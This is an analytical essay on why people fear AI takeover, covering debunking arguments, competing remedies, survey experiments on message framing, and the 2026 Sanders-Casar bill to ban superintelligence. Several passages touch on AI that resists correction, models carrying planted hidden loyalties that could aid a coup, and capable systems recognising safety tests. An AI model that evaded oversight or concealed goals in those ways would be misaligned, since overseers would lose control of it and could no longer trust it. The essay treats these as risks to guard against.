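1. People believe that AI could take over because of some process, such as watching films.
2. That process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The belief is therefore unjustified, unless people also have other grounds for it.

Philosophers say that a process like the one in the second premise doesn't track the truth. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is another example, because it would still show 20 if the room got colder.

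Losing a bad reason for a belief doesn't give someone a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a man would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent from the research he has read, but puts it at 30 percent because *The Matrix* made a strong impression on him. Once he realises this, he should lower his estimate to 5 percent rather than zero, because the film's influence on him isn't evidence that AI is safe.

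The argument also affects only people whose beliefs rely on the process. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot doesn't depend on any film, and neither does the finding that the coin-collecting agent ran to the wrong place. Someone who wants to reject such evidence has to find a fault in it.

Critics often skip that step. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess extreme risks, quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* story that called the danger "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". The story also quoted critics who said the claims sounded more like religion than research. Most ideas from the fringes are wrong, so this is a fair reason for initial doubt. But geologists dismissed the correct idea that continents move for decades, partly because the man who proposed it was a meteorologist.

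Debunking the fear of an AI takeover requires evidence that the fear has a particular cause, and that this cause would produce fear whether or not AI was dangerous. The evidence that films cause the fear is thin. If they do, the second condition is met, because screenwriters choose plots that sell tickets and would write about machine revolts even if AI were perfectly safe. Distrust of companies is a better guide to the danger, because it depends partly on what companies have done, and a firm that hid one fault may hide another. Experts' warnings are reliable to the extent that experts change their minds when the evidence changes. Debunking therefore works best against fear that came from films or from imagining an evil mind, and worst against fear that came from studying AI systems.

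The same test applies to optimism. An engineer whose shares will be worth $5 million if her company keeps growing has a motive to believe that its AI is safe, whether or not it is. Most of her colleagues agree with her, but they own shares too, and those who became alarmed may already have left. She should trust her confidence less for these reasons. But they don't show that the AI is dangerous, and critics still have to answer any technical argument she has for its safety.

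### From explanation to remedy

Some of the explanations don't imply that people are mistaken to be afraid. A warehouse worker who is told that her fear of an AI takeover is really a fear of her employer may agree, and that fear may be entirely reasonable. But she would then want a different problem solved.

| Explanation | Central problem | Who is mainly responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an evil mind | People misjudge what machines want | Companies that give chatbots human personalities | Clearer accounts of how AI works |
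| Fiction | People judge real AI by film plots | Journalists and campaigners who borrow the plots | Better public communication |
| Companies | A few firms have power that nobody checks | Executives and investors | Competition law, public ownership, labour rights |
| Governments | Officials can use AI to watch and coerce people | Political leaders, police and military commanders | Legal limits on state use of AI |
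| Loss of work and standing | People lose income, bargaining power and purpose | Employers, and lawmakers who set the rules for them | Secure incomes and a say in how employers use AI |
| Warnings, if they are correct | Developers can't reliably control what they build | Developers, and governments that let them continue | Alignment research and limits on development |

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If the warnings are wrong, the last row becomes another communication problem, and the experts are responsible for it.

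Calming people's fear of a danger can leave the danger unchanged. If a television drama makes a man afraid he has cancer, his doctor can reassure him by explaining how rare the disease is, but only a scan will show whether he has it. Similarly, a government could calm the public with a good information campaign while AI systems remained as hard to control as before. Worse, calmer voters might stop asking for research on how to control them.

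Schneier on Security starts from Ted Chiang's remark about capitalism and proposes remedies that target corporations. Companies would pay the energy and environmental costs of AI, governments would tax the profits and redistribute them, and regulators would enforce antitrust law strictly. Corporations would also owe duties to people other than their majority shareholders. The essay opposes pausing AI research and having the federal government screen the most advanced models, because these measures don't address who holds power.

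These reforms could do a great deal to restrain companies but very little to prevent misalignment. If regulators split one AI developer into five, each could still train a system with goals nobody intended, and each would be competing with four new rivals.

Competition law can hinder safety. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and a court might treat an agreement among AI companies to develop their models more slowly in much the same way. Someone who mainly fears a misaligned AI would want an exception to that rule, while someone who mainly fears monopoly would want it kept strict.

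### Policies on which the explanations conflict

A government could put all of its country's most advanced AI development into a single public project. People who fear misalignment might welcome this, because a project with no domestic competitors could stop for a year to test a model without losing customers. People who fear companies might like that companies would lose control, unless the same ones came back as contractors. People who fear the state would see it as close to the worst option, because it would give a few officials the exclusive access that makes an AI-assisted coup possible.

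Which side is right depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. Suppose the chance that someone uses AI to seize power is 2 percent with five competing companies and 15 percent with one government project. Suppose also that each developer, public or private, has the same chance of losing control of its AI, and that all these chances are independent. The chance of at least one of these disasters is then as follows.

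| Chance that any one developer loses control | Five companies | One government project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 24% |
| 2% | 11% | 17% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people with the same view of politicians could disagree about the project because one thinks AI is harder to control than the other does. The project would look better if it used the lack of competition to test more carefully, and worse if it were racing a similar project in another country.

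The open release of model weights divides people differently. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, study it or remove its safeguards. People who fear companies or governments have good reason to favour release, because it makes exclusive access much harder to keep. Schneier on Security praises Chinese developers for giving away smaller and cheaper models, and argues that their success shows that trying to keep AI secret is futile. A commenter objected that open models also make hacking, and soon bioweapons, available to everyone.

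For people who worry about misuse or misalignment, the main problem with releasing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model can switch off its own servers, but it can't recall the copies that thousands of other people are running. Waiting keeps both options open, since the developer can still publish the weights later. But waiting is also risky, because a small group with sole use of a very capable model might use the delay to secure its position. For workers, release could help or hurt. A free model could help a translator who had lost her job start a business, but it would also make translators cheaper to replace.

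Licensing would require developers to get official permission before they train or sell advanced AI. It has obvious appeal if the danger is misalignment, because a regulator could refuse permission to a developer that couldn't show its system was under control. Its appeal is less clear to people who fear companies, because a licence restrains the firms that hold one but, like a costly audit, can also shield them from smaller rivals. People who fear governments would worry about who issues the licences, since a minister could use them to reward firms that helped with surveillance. Published criteria and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce that risk but not remove it.

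### Audits and whistleblowers

Almost everyone in the debate has a reason to support independent audits, in which outside experts test a model and inspect how its developer built it. Auditors could look for unintended goals, false safety claims by the company, or a hidden loyalty that someone had planted in the model to help carry out a coup. Even people who think the fear comes entirely from *The Terminator* might want audits, because a clean result from credible inspectors would help reassure the public.

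The wider public seems to agree, at least in general terms. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91 percent of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74 percent who thought it very important, though "guardrails" could mean almost anything.

The disagreements return when someone has to design the audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. An AI company that chose and paid its auditors could create the same problem. Government auditors would avoid it, but people who distrust the government would want someone else to check the government's own systems. An auditor who looks only for misalignment could approve a surveillance system that works as the police intended.

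Whistleblower protection stops employers from punishing staff who report a danger. It would help with a company that hides failed tests as much as with an agency that spies illegally. Suppose ten engineers know about a serious fault, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40 percent. If legal protection raised each engineer's chance to 20 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 89 percent.

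Whistleblower protection helps only if someone has noticed a fault to report. Companies that hand more of their research to AI will have fewer engineers in a position to notice faults, which is a reason to have audits as well.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another dispute is whether talk of an AI takeover distracts people from present risks. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If such talk makes people care less about biased software or lost jobs, warnings about a takeover do harm even if they are true.

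Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants came from the survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology.

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

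Participants in the first experiment rated whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. The researchers realised that this question combined how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third they asked all three questions. The table shows the effects of reading the extinction headlines.

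| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
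| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *p* means chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

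If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they should have lowered people's ratings of those harms, but only one of the seven effects was negative. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the *Nature* editors would have feared. That result narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment, where the effect was slightly positive. Whichever headlines they had read, people in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

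The LessWrong forum essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the study to support the broader claim that worries about AI usually add to one another. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich article that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is sensible, because the experiments measured what individuals thought just after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can debate both. Even if no reader came to care less about biased software, months of coverage about extinction could still take up newspaper space, research money or committee time that would otherwise have gone to it.

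### Which messages win support

Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks. Campaigners have tested more directly what moves people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

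Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and messages about inequality appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced. The test didn't examine any of these reasons. It also only compared the messages with each other, so the one in last place might still persuade many people. The test took place eleven months before the warnings of September 2026, which may have made extinction feel less remote.

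The campaigners hope that people who mobilise over jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. But voters angry about layoffs could win a law that protects translators and does nothing about systems that resist correction. The campaigners' own focus groups suggest another obstacle. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the problem with politics.

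The same paper draws on a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It concludes that most people see AI as part of a set of social and economic changes that make life more stressful and less secure, rather than as a separate problem. If so, asking whether someone fears machines or companies may force a choice they wouldn't make themselves.

Framing, or presenting an issue so that some causes and remedies stand out, can lower support for regulation as well as raise it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive accounts lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising AI. Environmental damage is very different from a takeover, so the result provides little evidence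 about which fear leads people to support limits on advanced AI. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read about an uncontrollable AI, a reckless company or a dictator, then ask whether they supported licensing, antitrust action and limits on police use of AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Politicians can also appeal to more than one fear at once. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). This wording combines blame for company owners with fear of uncontrollable machines.

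Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold for the first kind, covering systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks.

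The bill would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Running at full speed, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 12 days. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

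The ban makes most sense as a response to fear of machines, because it would apply to a charity as much as to OpenAI. The charters would restrain companies. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders had already addressed ownership in June with a separate bill, which would create a public wealth fund through a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The superintelligence bill would appeal less to people who fear the state, because a cabinet department would decide who could build advanced AI and would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from it.

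Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees could lose their jobs under a ban, so financial interest is a poor explanation of their view.

An article in Common Dreams, replying to Sanders's earlier warnings, argued that fears of superintelligence really reflect how corporate leaders behave. In its account, people expect a smarter machine to be ruthless because ruthless people have been running the world. The article said Sanders's phrase "a runaway train with no brakes" described the rich people building AI, and it concluded that the catastrophe is already here in the form of ownership. But AI could have greedy owners and also be uncontrollable, and changing the owners would not make it controllable.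 The article also grants that nothing guarantees a superintelligence would be kinder than its makers.

Other critics think the ban covers too much. The bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions, and another is the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release said today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. By that description, the bill would ban products that companies now sell. Reason also objects that the bill would penalize reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that it never defines recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better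 AI. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thought some Republicans might support it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposed the ban on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supported an AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. He also called the proposal naive about measuring AI's abilities. For example, whether an AI beats people at "most tasks" depends on which tasks are listed. An AI that beats people at 60 of 100 listed tasks would qualify as superintelligent, but it would no longer qualify if someone added 50 tasks that require hands, because it would then beat them at only 60 of 150.

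Rather than a ban, Marcus preferred a rule that would let developers build more capable general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This rule would give a company that wanted to build superintelligence a strong commercial reason to pay for alignment research, which a permanent ban would not. But it would depend heavily on the authority's judgment and on tests that a capable system might recognise as tests.

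He also complained that the bill neglects AI's current risks. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the public can care about both current and catastrophic risks, but Congress passes few laws on AI, so a fight over superintelligence could well delay a law on present harms.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar answered this kind of concern by saying that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. That reply is weaker if many breakthroughs need systems above the threshold. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone wouldn't accept building it even to cure cancer, but someone who thinks the fear comes from films would see only the lost cures.

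The objection about China also divides people by which danger they fear. Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Pausing alone could be a serious mistake if the danger is a hostile government with obedient AI. But if the danger is a machine that nobody can control, the country that builds it first wins nothing, and an American machine would be as bad as a Chinese one.

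On either view, an agreement that both countries could check would be better than a pause by only one. The bill would direct the new department to seek such an agreement with the State Department's help, and Sanders compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest first step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".
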